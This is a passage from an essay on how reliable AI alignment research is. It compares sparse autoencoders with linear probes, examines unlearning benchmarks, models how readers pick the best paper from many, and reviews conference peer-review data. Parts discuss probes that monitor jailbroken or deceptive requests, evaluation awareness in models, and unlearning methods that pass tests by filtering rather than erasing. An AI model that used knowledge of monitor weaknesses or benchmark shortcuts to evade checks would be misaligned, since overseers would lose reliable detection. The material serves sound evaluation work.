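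Researchers can also create a ground truth, for example by training a model on invented facts so that they know exactly what it has learned. They can then check whether a test detects those facts. This artificial case may differ from the real one, but if a test fails on it, researchers have little reason to rely on the test when they don't know the answer. Navaie stresses how hard it is to prove that a model will never do something, and also points out that clinical trials can't cover every kind of patient. Such trials still make claims about treatments easier to check.

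### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler tools?

Some of the clearest re-tests come from interpretability, and many of them are about sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the numbers inside one layer of a model as a combination of a few features, drawn from many thousands that it learns without labels. Researchers hope that each feature will match a recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so that they can monitor the feature to detect the concept, or turn the feature up to steer the model towards the concept.

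In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these uses with simpler methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from existing lists of autoencoder features, then had another language model write 144 training examples per concept. For detection, they measured the AUC (0.5 is chance). For steering, a language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. They chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

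| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (introduced in the same paper) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

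Difference in means is a very simple method that averages the model's activations over texts that contain a concept and subtracts the average over texts that don't. It beat the autoencoders at both tasks. For steering, asking the model to mention the concept worked far better than either method.

The detection scores are less informative than they look. A classifier that only counts words, without using the model's internals, scored 0.914. A language model wrote the texts, which probably contained giveaway words. The autoencoders' score also rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the team used the training examples to pick features, so many of the original, automatically generated labels must have been poor. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that better labels might improve the results.

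Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better labels. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features active on posts with a particular tag. Using the 50 best matches from each forum, they steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model about as well as *AxBench* had with LoRA. The method also worked on four forums and one layer that they hadn't used for tuning. With 100 randomly chosen features and the old labels, they got scores close to the original ones, so the earlier result was reproducible, though it had understated how well the technique works.

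Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison with LoRA favors feature steering. They selected the features most likely to work, while *AxBench* sampled its concepts from a list. They also reused the LoRA score from *AxBench*, which was measured with the old labels. Prompting did better with their new, simpler labels, and LoRA might have too. Prompting remained ahead in both studies, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a form of controlled damage that makes a model less useful in practice.

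In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted results on a use more directly related to safety. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 from other data sets, with jailbreaks the detectors hadn't seen. They expected autoencoder features to cope better with this change, because detectors that use a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

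An ordinary linear probe, fitted directly to the model's internal activations, did better than the autoencoder features on the new data, with an AUC of 0.999. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples well. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they lost accuracy on the new data. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the best features for spotting harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this before training the probes, so the probes' excellent results are partly due to the autoencoders.

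In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions on a wide range of classification tasks. They found that simple methods could also match what had seemed to be special strengths of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), including finding accidental patterns in data. In a blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first and then lost their advantage once the researchers had worked hard on the baseline.

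These two studies aren't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. But Smith and colleagues also cite Apollo Research, a separate safety organisation, which found that linear probes beat autoencoders at detecting deception. An Anthropic team, however, found that autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. Google DeepMind's team responded to the overall pattern by making fundamental autoencoder research a lower priority, but it still uses autoencoders to explore puzzling behaviour.

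### Which sparse autoencoder is better?

Many interpretability papers propose small improvements to sparse autoencoders, and SAEBench is the standard suite of tests for ranking the different versions. Chanin (2026) checked six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommends dropping two. At some settings, these two gave an autoencoder a lower score the longer it trained.

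Scores varied by chance even when the autoencoder stayed the same. Chanin ran each measure five times on one autoencoder, changing only the seed. At one setting, the measure Targeted Probe Perturbation averaged 0.094, and two single-run scores would have had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. For the best measure, which averaged 0.800, a difference of 0.008 was enough. That measure is based on Kantamneni and colleagues' study and uses 113 data sets, while an older version uses five.

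Chanin then trained four similar autoencoders that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the four with any confidence, and four of those measured how accurately the autoencoder reproduced the model's internal numbers. On nine other scores, a different autoencoder came first with each seed. The tests' results were much more consistent with one another on autoencoders of very different designs, so large improvements should still be visible.

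*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares normal autoencoders with ones in which a major part kept its random starting values. When a classifier could use five features, the partly random versions scored only 3 to 8% worse. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned the model's real concepts.

The Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns nested sets of features, has held up better. On SAEBench it produced good features even though it was relatively poor at reproducing the model's internal numbers. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) repeated the comparison on artificial data, where the true features are known, using five seeds at each setting, with the same result. The design that was best at reproducing the numbers had poor features, so researchers who judged autoencoders mainly on reproduction would have picked the wrong one. Smith and colleagues,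 who were otherwise pessimistic about autoencoders, also named the Matryoshka design as a hopeful sign. It was a fairly small change to an existing method, of the kind that critics of incremental papers might have dismissed.

### Safeguards and unlearning

Safeguards are supposed to work against people trying to defeat them, so the authors' own tests are a particularly poor guide to how well they work. In a 2025 re-test of twelve published defences, most were far weaker than their authors had reported.

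Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as private information or knowledge useful for making weapons. Ideally, researchers would compare the result with a model retrained from scratch without that material, but this is too expensive for large models. Most papers instead use two sets of questions, a "forget" set that the model should now fail and a "retain" set that it should still answer. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used this design. The two most popular benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, appeared in 31%.

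TOFU is a benchmark of questions about invented authors, some of whom the model should forget. Thaker and colleagues joined a question about an author to forget with one about an author to keep. A model that had forgotten only the first author would still answer the second question. Two unlearning methods had done well on the second question when it was asked alone, but one tended to refuse both questions when they were joined. The other, ECO, answered both correctly in one example and often refused both in others.

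On WMDP, the team took harmless multiple-choice questions from the retain set and replaced one wrong answer with the name of a virus often mentioned in the material to be forgotten. The original model generally did slightly better on the changed questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. A model treated with RMU, the benchmark's own main unlearning method, lost 28 percentage points of accuracy across all subjects. A version with extra training to make it more robust fell below random guessing in every category the team tested.

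Thaker and colleagues also showed that a method can score well without removing anything from the model. Their filter for TOFU searched for the names of the authors to be forgotten and returned a standard refusal whenever it found one. It made no mistakes on the retain set and caught at least 99.7% of the forget set. The first version of ECO appears to have used a similar shortcut for WMDP, in which its classifier identified harmless questions by the word "college" in their introduction. When Thaker and colleagues removed the introduction, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing.

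Despite these results, a filter can be a sensible safeguard if developers describe it as one. But someone reading only the published scores couldn't tell a filter from a method that had erased the knowledge.

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested measures of a model's remaining knowledge against a constructed ground truth. They trained 30 models on the facts about TOFU's fictional writers, often paraphrased or in a different format, and 30 on similar material without those facts. A good measure should give the first group higher scores. ROUGE, a common measure of how much an answer overlaps with the correct text, did so with an AUC of 0.79, which means it would misorder about one in five pairs made up of one model from each group.

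Dorna and colleagues also compared eight unlearning methods on ten measures, and SimNPO came first. They acknowledge limitations in how they combined the measures into a ranking, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive evidence for SimNPO. Their code may be more valuable than the ranking. It puts nine methods and three benchmarks in one place, and the maintainers of the TOFU and MUSE benchmarks now direct users to it.

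Progress since then has been uneven. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a July survey, found that researchers still had no common standard and that their results were hard to compare directly. In October, *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applied Dorna and colleagues' approach to models that handle images as well as text. It warns that the measures can miss knowledge a model still has, and that their results can change after routine steps such as compressing the model.

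### How often does anyone check?

In a pilot study published in July 2026, Navaie examined ten alignment papers: four on preference training, three on red-teaming or evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim, giving a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 27.8% for the share of papers that cite one. This is the best-known figure for independent checks, and Navaie uses it to support a proposed code of research practice.

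That interval accounts only for sampling error. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second coder would have agreed. A larger study with at least 30 papers and two coders is under way.

The figure also leaves out replications published after the paper. A new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own result, because other people have to read the paper before they can repeat the work. The original DPO paper could have scored zero, although several teams have since compared DPO with its rivals. The pilot is good evidence that alignment researchers seldom arrange an outside check before publishing. Measuring how often anyone checks afterwards would require following a sample of papers for several years and searching for later tests of their claims.

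Four of the ten papers in the pilot reported worst-case or adversarial results. These were the three on red-teaming or evaluation and the one on robustness. None of the papers on preference training or interpretability did.

### Methods that held up

Linear probes have perhaps the best record of any method in these studies. They were among the best detectors in *AxBench*, nearly perfect on unfamiliar jailbreaks in Google DeepMind's tests, and better than autoencoders in Apollo Research's work on deception. These results came from different teams using different tasks and models. Probes also take little enough compute to run on every request, and Smith and colleagues expect that developers could already use them to monitor advanced models for unsafe behaviour.

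A detection score of 0.999 doesn't show that linear probes are reliable against every threat. The score suggests that the test had become too easy, and the same team chose both the training data and the new jailbreaks. The probes' success at detection also doesn't extend to control, since they were among the worst steering methods in *AxBench*.

Simple steering methods have a more mixed record, but they can be useful where prompting has an obvious weakness. Nanda points to Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being evaluated, in which simple activation steering worked better than complex methods. Prompting may work poorly there, since telling a model that it isn't being tested could make it suspect that it is. *AxBench* tested whether models could be made to bring up particular topics, which is much easier to request in words, so its low steering scores don't rule out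 using steering where prompting is weak.

DPO has also lasted, in that most variants have struggled to beat it after careful tuning. Much of the evidence for both DPO and linear probes comes from people working on something else. Kantamneni's team wanted autoencoders to outperform linear probes, and Google DeepMind's team expected autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar data. Both teams used linear probes as the baseline and had no reason to exaggerate how well the probes worked. A paper on a new method can therefore independently test an old one, even if the new method fails, provided that the researchers tune the old method properly and publish the result.

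## When does a larger number of papers help the search for better methods?

Much of the reputation of linear probes and DPO comes from papers that tried to beat them, so a large literature has already been useful in at least one way. Advocates of open posting also argue that more papers make better methods easier to find. Whether they are right depends mainly on how much worse readers get at judging each paper as the number grows. A simple model shows how much accuracy readers can lose before more papers stop helping.

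### The case for volume

Researchers can rarely tell in advance which idea will work, so the best result should improve as more people try things. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay critical of the field's theoretical work, argues that nearly all progress in deep learning came from experiments, often with "dumb hacks", and that alignment will probably go the same way. Some sciences have advanced differently, as when Einstein reached general relativity largely by reasoning from principles. But if the essay is right about alignment, the number of experiments matters a great deal.

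Useful methods have come from both crowded and unfashionable areas. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper on machine translation, when many groups were already publishing small changes to translation networks. Training ever larger language models was unpopular with many academics in 2019 because it didn't look new. Someone filtering papers by the taste of the time might have dropped OpenAI's early work on it. These examples are hand-picked successes, and nobody keeps a similar list of crowded areas that produced nothing.

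Newcomers can also bring tools that a field lacks. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and a harsh critic of most work in the field, writes in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that physicists often see how to approach problems that leave others stuck. A repository that doesn't require peer review makes it easier for such people to take part.

Avasthi, who opposes arXiv's new submission limit, defends small and unfinished papers in particular. A figure with its data, a small change to a method, or a failed analysis can help another laboratory months or years before a polished paper would appear. Failed attempts may be the most useful, because other people will repeat them if they go unpublished. For example, Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders gave other teams a reason to check simple probes first.

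Finally, more papers give researchers more methods to compare in controlled studies. Gorbatovski and colleagues could show that pairwise losses tend to do better than pointwise ones only because other people had already invented several of each. A paper that adds little by itself can still provide a useful method for someone else's comparison.

### How good is the best of 1,000 papers?

Suppose that each paper proposes a method with some true quality, and that readers rank the papers by a selection signal, such as the reported score. Put both on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that they follow a normal distribution with correlation r. If r is 1, the ranking is perfect, and if r is 0, it is worthless. A reader who sees a signal of s should expect a quality of r × s, so

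expected quality of the top-ranked paper = r × E(N)

where E(N) is the expected highest of N draws from a normal distribution, the same quantity that gave an author an advantage of 1.87 standard deviations from trying 20 useless settings. There, r was 0 and all of the advantage was luck.

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares ways to compute E(N) and lists its values up to N = 200. For larger N, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴, which works up to N = 100 million. Because ln(ln N) grows extremely slowly, the benefit of extra papers does too.

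E(N) is about 2.51 for 100 papers and 3.24 for 1,000, so the top-ranked paper of 1,000 is 29% better than the top-ranked paper of 100 if r stays the same. The gain shrinks as r falls, and disappears once r has fallen by about 23%, to 2.51 / 3.24 of its earlier value.

| Growth in papers | E(N) before | E(N) after | Fall in r that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 39% |
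| 100 to 200 | 2.51 | 2.75 | 9% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 23% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3.24 | 3.85 | 16% |

A 23% fall in r, from 0.6 to 0.46, can look small in practice. It lowers the chance that the better of two randomly chosen papers has the higher score from 70% to 65%, but that is enough to cancel the benefit of 900 extra papers. Nobody appears to have measured r for alignment papers, let alone how it has changed since 2023.

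E(N) grows more slowly as N increases, so an additional paper raises it far more in a small subfield. The conference tracker lists five papers on model organisms and 457 on alignment training. Ten more papers would raise E(N) from 1.16 to 1.74 for model organisms, but by less than 0.01 for alignment training.

### Does each paper get less scrutiny?

Papers need not get less scrutiny as a field grows, because new authors also read and review papers. If twice as many people write twice as many papers, each paper can get as much attention as before. The problem arises when the same people write more, because the number of papers then grows faster than the number of people who can check them. Boboris reports that repositories are seeing a sharp rise in submissions per author, and that arXiv's submissions for September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and moderators. Submissions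 reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

Suppose that a paper's score is its true quality plus a random error, which shrinks as more independent tests of the method are averaged. If the correlation r between score and quality is 0.6, the top-ranked of 100 papers has an expected quality of 1.50 standard deviations above the mean. If the field grows to 1,000 papers and each gets half as many tests, r drops to 0.47 and the expected quality is still about 1.5. If the total number of tests stays fixed, each paper gets a tenth as many, r drops to 0.23, and the expected quality falls to 0.75. Spreading a fixed number of tests evenly over ten times as many papers helps only if r was initially above 0.96.

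Instead of spreading tests evenly across all 1,000 papers, a reader could pick 100 at random, test them as carefully as before and ignore the rest. This would bring the expected quality back to 1.50. Screening all the papers roughly and then testing the survivors carefully would do even better. So extra papers of the same standard need not hurt a reader who ignores most of them. Extra papers do harm when they weaken a signal that everyone relies on, such as conference review, or when they are worse than the existing papers.

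### Weaker papers and near-copies

The next table keeps r at 0.6 for the original 100 papers and assumes all papers are tested equally carefully. The reader picks the paper with the top score without knowing which papers are weaker.

| Papers | Expected quality of the reader's choice |
|---|---|
| The original 100 | 1.50 |
| 900 more of the same standard | 1.94 |
| 900 more, half a standard deviation weaker on average | 1.54 |
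| 900 more, a full standard deviation weaker on average | 1.29 |
| 900 near-copies (nine for each original) with the same errors | 1.50 |
| 900 near-copies with independent errors, and the reader averages each group of ten | 2.31 |

Papers that are half a standard deviation weaker add almost nothing, and papers that are a full standard deviation weaker make the reader's choice worse. Few of the weaker papers are excellent, but there are so many that one often ranks first by luck. A reader who knew which papers belonged to the weaker group could discount their scores and avoid the loss. With a more accurate signal (r = 0.9), even the weakest group in the table would raise the expected quality slightly, from 2.26 to 2.31.

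The value of near-copies depends on whether their tests are independent. If ten papers test essentially the same idea against the same badly tuned baseline, they share the same error, and the reader learns no more from all ten than from one. But if ten teams test the idea independently, the average of their results is much more reliable than a single result. At this level of noise, a reader does better with ten independent tests of each of 100 ideas than with one test of each of 1,000.

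Real variants probably fall somewhere in between. Papers on DPO variants often use the same models, preference data and benchmarks, so their errors are correlated. Each team also reports the settings that suited its own variant, and a variant may really differ from similar ones. All these papers repeatedly test the baseline, DPO, which may be why researchers know how well it works much more precisely than they know how well any of its variants does.

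### What if a few methods are far better than the rest?

Under a normal distribution, extreme quality is very rare. Research may have a heavier tail, with a handful of methods worth more than hundreds of ordinary ones. Suppose that each extra standard deviation of quality makes a method about 2.7 times as useful. With r = 0.6, the top-ranked of 100 papers would then be 6.4 times as useful as a typical paper, on average, and the top-ranked of 1,000 would be 9.8 times as useful. This gain is more than half, compared with 29% under the normal distribution. Heavy tails therefore make extra papers much more valuable to a reader who can still judge them equally well, but a 26% fall in r would cancel the gain, only slightly more than the 23% needed before.

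This calculation gives only quality a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied what happens when the errors have one. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. They describe a measure M as the true goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

They then ask how M and G are related among the options with the highest M, and name research papers as one kind of option. If the errors are normally distributed, a higher score still indicates higher quality among the top options, but ever more weakly. If quality has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat thicker tail, being more selective eventually stops helping. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality, the relation reverses, and among the very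 highest scores a higher score indicates lower quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be when errors have thick tails. If the correlation between how good papers look and how good they are is 0.9, a reader shouldn't narrow the choice further than about the top half. Safely picking out the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. A reader who looks only at the most impressive of 1,000 preprints is even more selective, choosing the top 0.1%.

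Software faults and broken baselines are an obvious source of such errors in machine learning, because they can produce enormous gains. Suppose one paper in 100 contains a fault that adds five standard deviations to its score. The highest-scoring paper among 1,000 will almost always be one of the ten or so with the fault. With r = 0.6, its expected quality is about 0.9, less than half of what the highest-scoring paper's would be without the faults.

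The errors may also be largest for the worst methods. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) allows the error to depend on quality and constructs a case in which the highest scores correspond to the lowest quality. Something similar could happen if researchers whose methods don't work keep trying new settings until one shows a gain, while those whose methods work stop early.

Whether to believe a spectacular result therefore depends on whether very large improvements or very large errors are more common. In preference training, careful comparisons find small differences between methods, while bad settings can lower DPO's score by hundreds of Elo points, so a huge reported gain is more likely to be an error than a breakthrough. A large gain is easier to believe in a new area where nobody has tried the obvious ideas.

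### When is the best result all that matters?

*a model of strong link science and peer review*, a blog post that builds on an essay by the psychologist Adam Mastroianni, argues that science is much like a javelin competition, where only the longest throw counts. If the top few percent of projects produce most of the progress, removing the bottom half changes little, and a filter that sometimes removes an unusual but excellent project could do more harm than good. The selection model supports the claim that removing the bottom half changes little. With r = 0.6, the top-ranked of 1,000 papers is worse than the average paper only about 1% of the time, so deleting every below-average paper would hardly affect the reader's choice.

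But people also use papers without ranking them first. A developer who takes the first plausible method from a search gets a roughly average paper, and weak papers lower that average. A bad paper can also do damage outside research, as a fraudulent 1998 study did by linking a childhood vaccine to autism.

In alignment, this difference matters most for safeguards. Suppose a method is fit to rely on only if its quality is above 1. With r = 0.6, the top-ranked of 100 papers has about a 27% chance of falling short, and the top-ranked of 1,000 has about a 13% chance. Having ten times as many papers roughly halves the risk, but no sensible developer would accept a 13% risk for a filter that blocks instructions for weapons. Reducing it further requires tests of that particular filter, which 9,000 more preprints on other filters wouldn't provide.

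How the safeguards combine also matters. If an attacker has to defeat several independent safeguards in turn, the best one can make up for a poor one. But when each covers a different danger, overall safety is only as good as the worst safeguard. The chance that at least one has a hidden failure then grows with the number of safeguards, just as the chance of a false positive grows when ten teams test the same worthless idea.

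### Do researchers crowd where results come easily?

All of this assumes that papers address the right problems. Wentworth says that most alignment papers don't, and compares the field to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In the post, Wentworth mostly takes this as given and tries to explain why it happens.

Wentworth's main explanation is a story about two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge the answer more easily. He soon has some modest results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. When this happens across a field, most people end up working on easy problems,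 whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth adds that people who see no way to start on a problem tend to turn away from it, then find reasons why an easier one is useful.

In terms of the selection model, Wentworth claims that r is close to zero if quality means helping to control a highly capable AI system. If r were zero, more papers couldn't help, because r × E(N) would be zero for any N. The subfield counts are consistent with this claim, since papers on scheming and control are rare. Several researchers have also written that short grants pushed them to produce quick papers when they would have preferred to spend longer on a hard problem.

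Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, and many critics disagree with the post on this point. One reviewer on the same site argues that much of what it condemns is sensible prioritisation, because people's time is often better spent on problems they can make progress on. The reviewer also cites the researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor and a few people do good work anyway. Defenders of the post answer that they worry mainly about poor work attracting the most attention and recruits, rather than about how much of it there is. But language modelling advanced even though academics at first paid little attention to some of its most important papers, so a field can apparently advance for a while despite poor taste.

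Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so at least some of them must be wrong. A researcher who refuses to be distracted by easier questions may therefore spend years on an irrelevant problem. A researcher can also fail in the opposite way to Bob, by continuing without results, and some early alignment research programmes have made little progress after many years.

Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics PhD graduate and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He blames the present situation largely on recruitment through university student clubs. MATS, the training programme, disputes this, reporting that only about 20% of its participants over four recent rounds were undergraduates and that about half of those it accepts are working professionals.

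An easier remedy would be for Alice to publish. If she posted a short account of why her approach failed, the next person could start from there, and funders would have something to judge her by. At present the literature includes Bob's modest results but nothing from her months of work. Such papers would add to the volume, and they are among the small, unpolished results that Avasthi wants repositories to accept.

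## Can peer review, citation counts and submission limits pick out the better work?

Since late 2025, arXiv and several conferences have limited who can submit papers and how many they can submit, contrary to what Avasthi recommends. Peer review and citation counts are older ways of coping with more papers than anyone can read. Peer review is the only one of these filters in which somebody is supposed to examine a paper's main claims before recommending it. The others mostly determine which papers get attention.

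### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of submissions to two committees that worked separately, to measure how much decisions depend on who reviews a paper. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the first experiment, look back on it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

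| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted (including withdrawals) | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions if both had chosen at random | about 38% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.4% | 50.6% |

Committees choosing at random would have turned down about three-quarters of each other's accepted papers, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by much. The 2021 figure for split decisions also slightly understates disagreement, because it counts 118 papers as agreements even though their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. The committees split on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

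Many of the splits did little harm. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews, 48% of those who replied said the paper was borderline. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. So reviewers do test claims, but a paper with a serious flaw can get through if it is assigned to reviewers who miss the flaw.

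The conference's choice of which papers to highlight is even less informative. In 2021 the two committees picked 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for talks or other special attention, and agreed on only three. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a review score is personal opinion. They treated the score that reviewer j gives paper i as a sum of three parts:

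score = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here f is the quality that all the paper's reviewers agree on, b is how generous the reviewer generally is, and ε is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. With generosity removed, about half of the remaining variation was opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

The true share of variation that comes from personal opinion is probably higher. Cortes and Lawrence say their model predicts a correlation of 0.50 between the two committees' scores, close to the 0.55 they observed. But that prediction is for two single reviews. Each committee averaged at least three reviews, which should have raised the correlation to about 0.75. The observed 0.55 implies that two single reviews would correlate at only about 0.29, and that about 70% of the variation would be personal opinion. One possible reason for the gap is that reviewers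 on the same committee influence one another.

### Has growth made reviewing worse?

*Explaining the New Policies*, a document from the theory of computing conference STOC, reports that ICLR received about 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICML 2026 had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. The evidence up to 2025 that reviewing has deteriorated under this load is surprisingly weak.

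NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between its two experiments with no visible change in consistency. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed at ICLR in each year from 2017 to 2025. With two reviewers per paper, disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year. But researchers increasingly withdrew low-scoring papers before a decision, so a higher proportion of the remaining papers were close calls. When Huang included the withdrawn papers, the rise fell to 0.21 points a year, which could easily be due to chance. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) measured the quality of reviews at computer science conferences and found no consistent decline in the median.

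Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, reach a gloomier conclusion from the scores reviewers gave before any discussion. They fitted a statistical model to each year's scores and used it to simulate the conference, accepting the top 32% of papers by average score. "Quality" in their model means whatever a paper's reviewers agree on, so it isn't an independent measure of whether the paper is right.

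| | 2023 | 2025 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed papers | 4,833 | 11,423 | 40,458 |
| Correlation between two reviews of a paper | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Accepted papers that belong in the top 32% | 67.5% | 64.8% | 58.5% |
| Chance of rejecting a paper from the top tenth | 13% | 16% | 25% |

Careless reviewing doesn't explain the decline up to 2025, because reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before. The papers had become harder to tell apart by their scores. Clear recommendations to accept fell from 12.0% of ratings to 7.8%, and 60% of ratings fell in the two marginal grades. Either the extra papers were mostly middling or reviewers had become reluctant to give high marks, and the scores can't show which.

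The drop in 2027 has a clearer cause. ICLR had about three reviews per paper instead of four, and its scale had four grades instead of six. Those changes account for 4.7 of the 5.4 points by which the accepted list worsened between 2026 and 2027, so most of the harm from volume that year came through the reviewing shortcuts that accompanied it.

Arbuzov and colleagues accept that the final scores, which Huang used, show no such trend up to 2025. Reviewers revise their scores after reading the authors' replies and each other's comments, nearly always upwards. This brings the scores for a paper closer together but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 during discussion. Stable agreement in the final scores is therefore fairly weak evidence that reviewers still identify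 the better papers as well as they did. However, Arbuzov's team is promoting its own reviewing system, and the team's simulations leave out anything reviewers learn from authors' replies.

The earlier selection model shows roughly how this loss of accuracy affects a reader. If any two reviews of a paper correlate at 0.27, the average of four reviews has a correlation r of about 0.77 with the quality reviewers agree on. With three reviews and a correlation of 0.19, r is about 0.64, which is 17% lower. A 12% fall would have been enough to cancel the benefit of choosing from 40,458 papers instead of 4,833. On these assumptions, the top-rated paper of 2027 would stand out slightly less from its year's average than the top-rated paper of 2023 did.

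More reviewing would take a lot of time for a small gain. Giving each paper in 2027 as many reviews as in 2026 would have required about 33,000 more reviews, or some 50 working years, and raised the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance from 58.5% to 60.8%. Readers would probably learn more if that time were spent rerunning experiments. Rules on reviewers' use of AI also seem to make little difference. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes a randomised trial at ICML in which a ban had almost no effect on decisions, perhaps partly because some reviewers broke it, as 22.5% of those surveyed under the ban admitted doing.

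None of these studies looks at alignment papers separately. Reviewers at general conferences may find it harder to judge a claim about deception than one about image recognition, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Do citations identify the better papers?

Citations have the advantage of coming from people who have had time to use a paper. Seven years after NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence compared the review scores of submitted papers with their citations (on a logarithmic scale). The correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, among the 414 accepted papers and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

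They conclude that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers and poor at spotting strong ones. This is plausible, but part of the difference could be statistical. The accepted papers had been selected using nearly the same scores, and a correlation usually shrinks when the sample includes only high-scoring papers. The result also doesn't show whether the reviewers or the citations were the better guide to quality.

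Reviewers' confidence in their own judgement predicted citations better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect this reflects clear writing, which makes reviewers more confident and later authors more likely to cite the paper. A clearly written paper is easier to check but can still have a badly tuned baseline.

Citations are an even worse guide to whether a result is true. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), compared citation counts with the outcomes of large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science journals, and found that the papers that failed to replicate had more citations. Only 12% of the papers that cited the original after a failed replication acknowledged the failure. Being surprising may help a result attract citations, but surprising results are also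 more likely to be wrong. Citations might be a better guide in machine learning, since people who cite a method often run it, but there is no comparable study for alignment.

Early citation counts also depend on when a paper came out and who wrote it. Feldman, Lo and Ammar (2018) found that, among papers accepted by leading computer science conferences, those posted on arXiv before the decision had 65% more citations in the following year than those posted afterwards, even after adjusting for the authors' earlier citation record. Authors may have posted their best work early, so this doesn't prove that early posting causes more citations, but it does make first-year counts a poor way to compare two preprints. Chu and Evans also found that crowding can help famous papers stay famous.

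High citation counts are more useful for deciding what to test. An error in a widely cited method affects more later work, and someone has probably already published code for the method.

### arXiv's four new rules

arXiv tightened its rules four times in a year.

| From | Rule | What it mainly checks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer science reviews and position papers need prior acceptance by a peer-reviewed journal or conference | Another venue's verdict |
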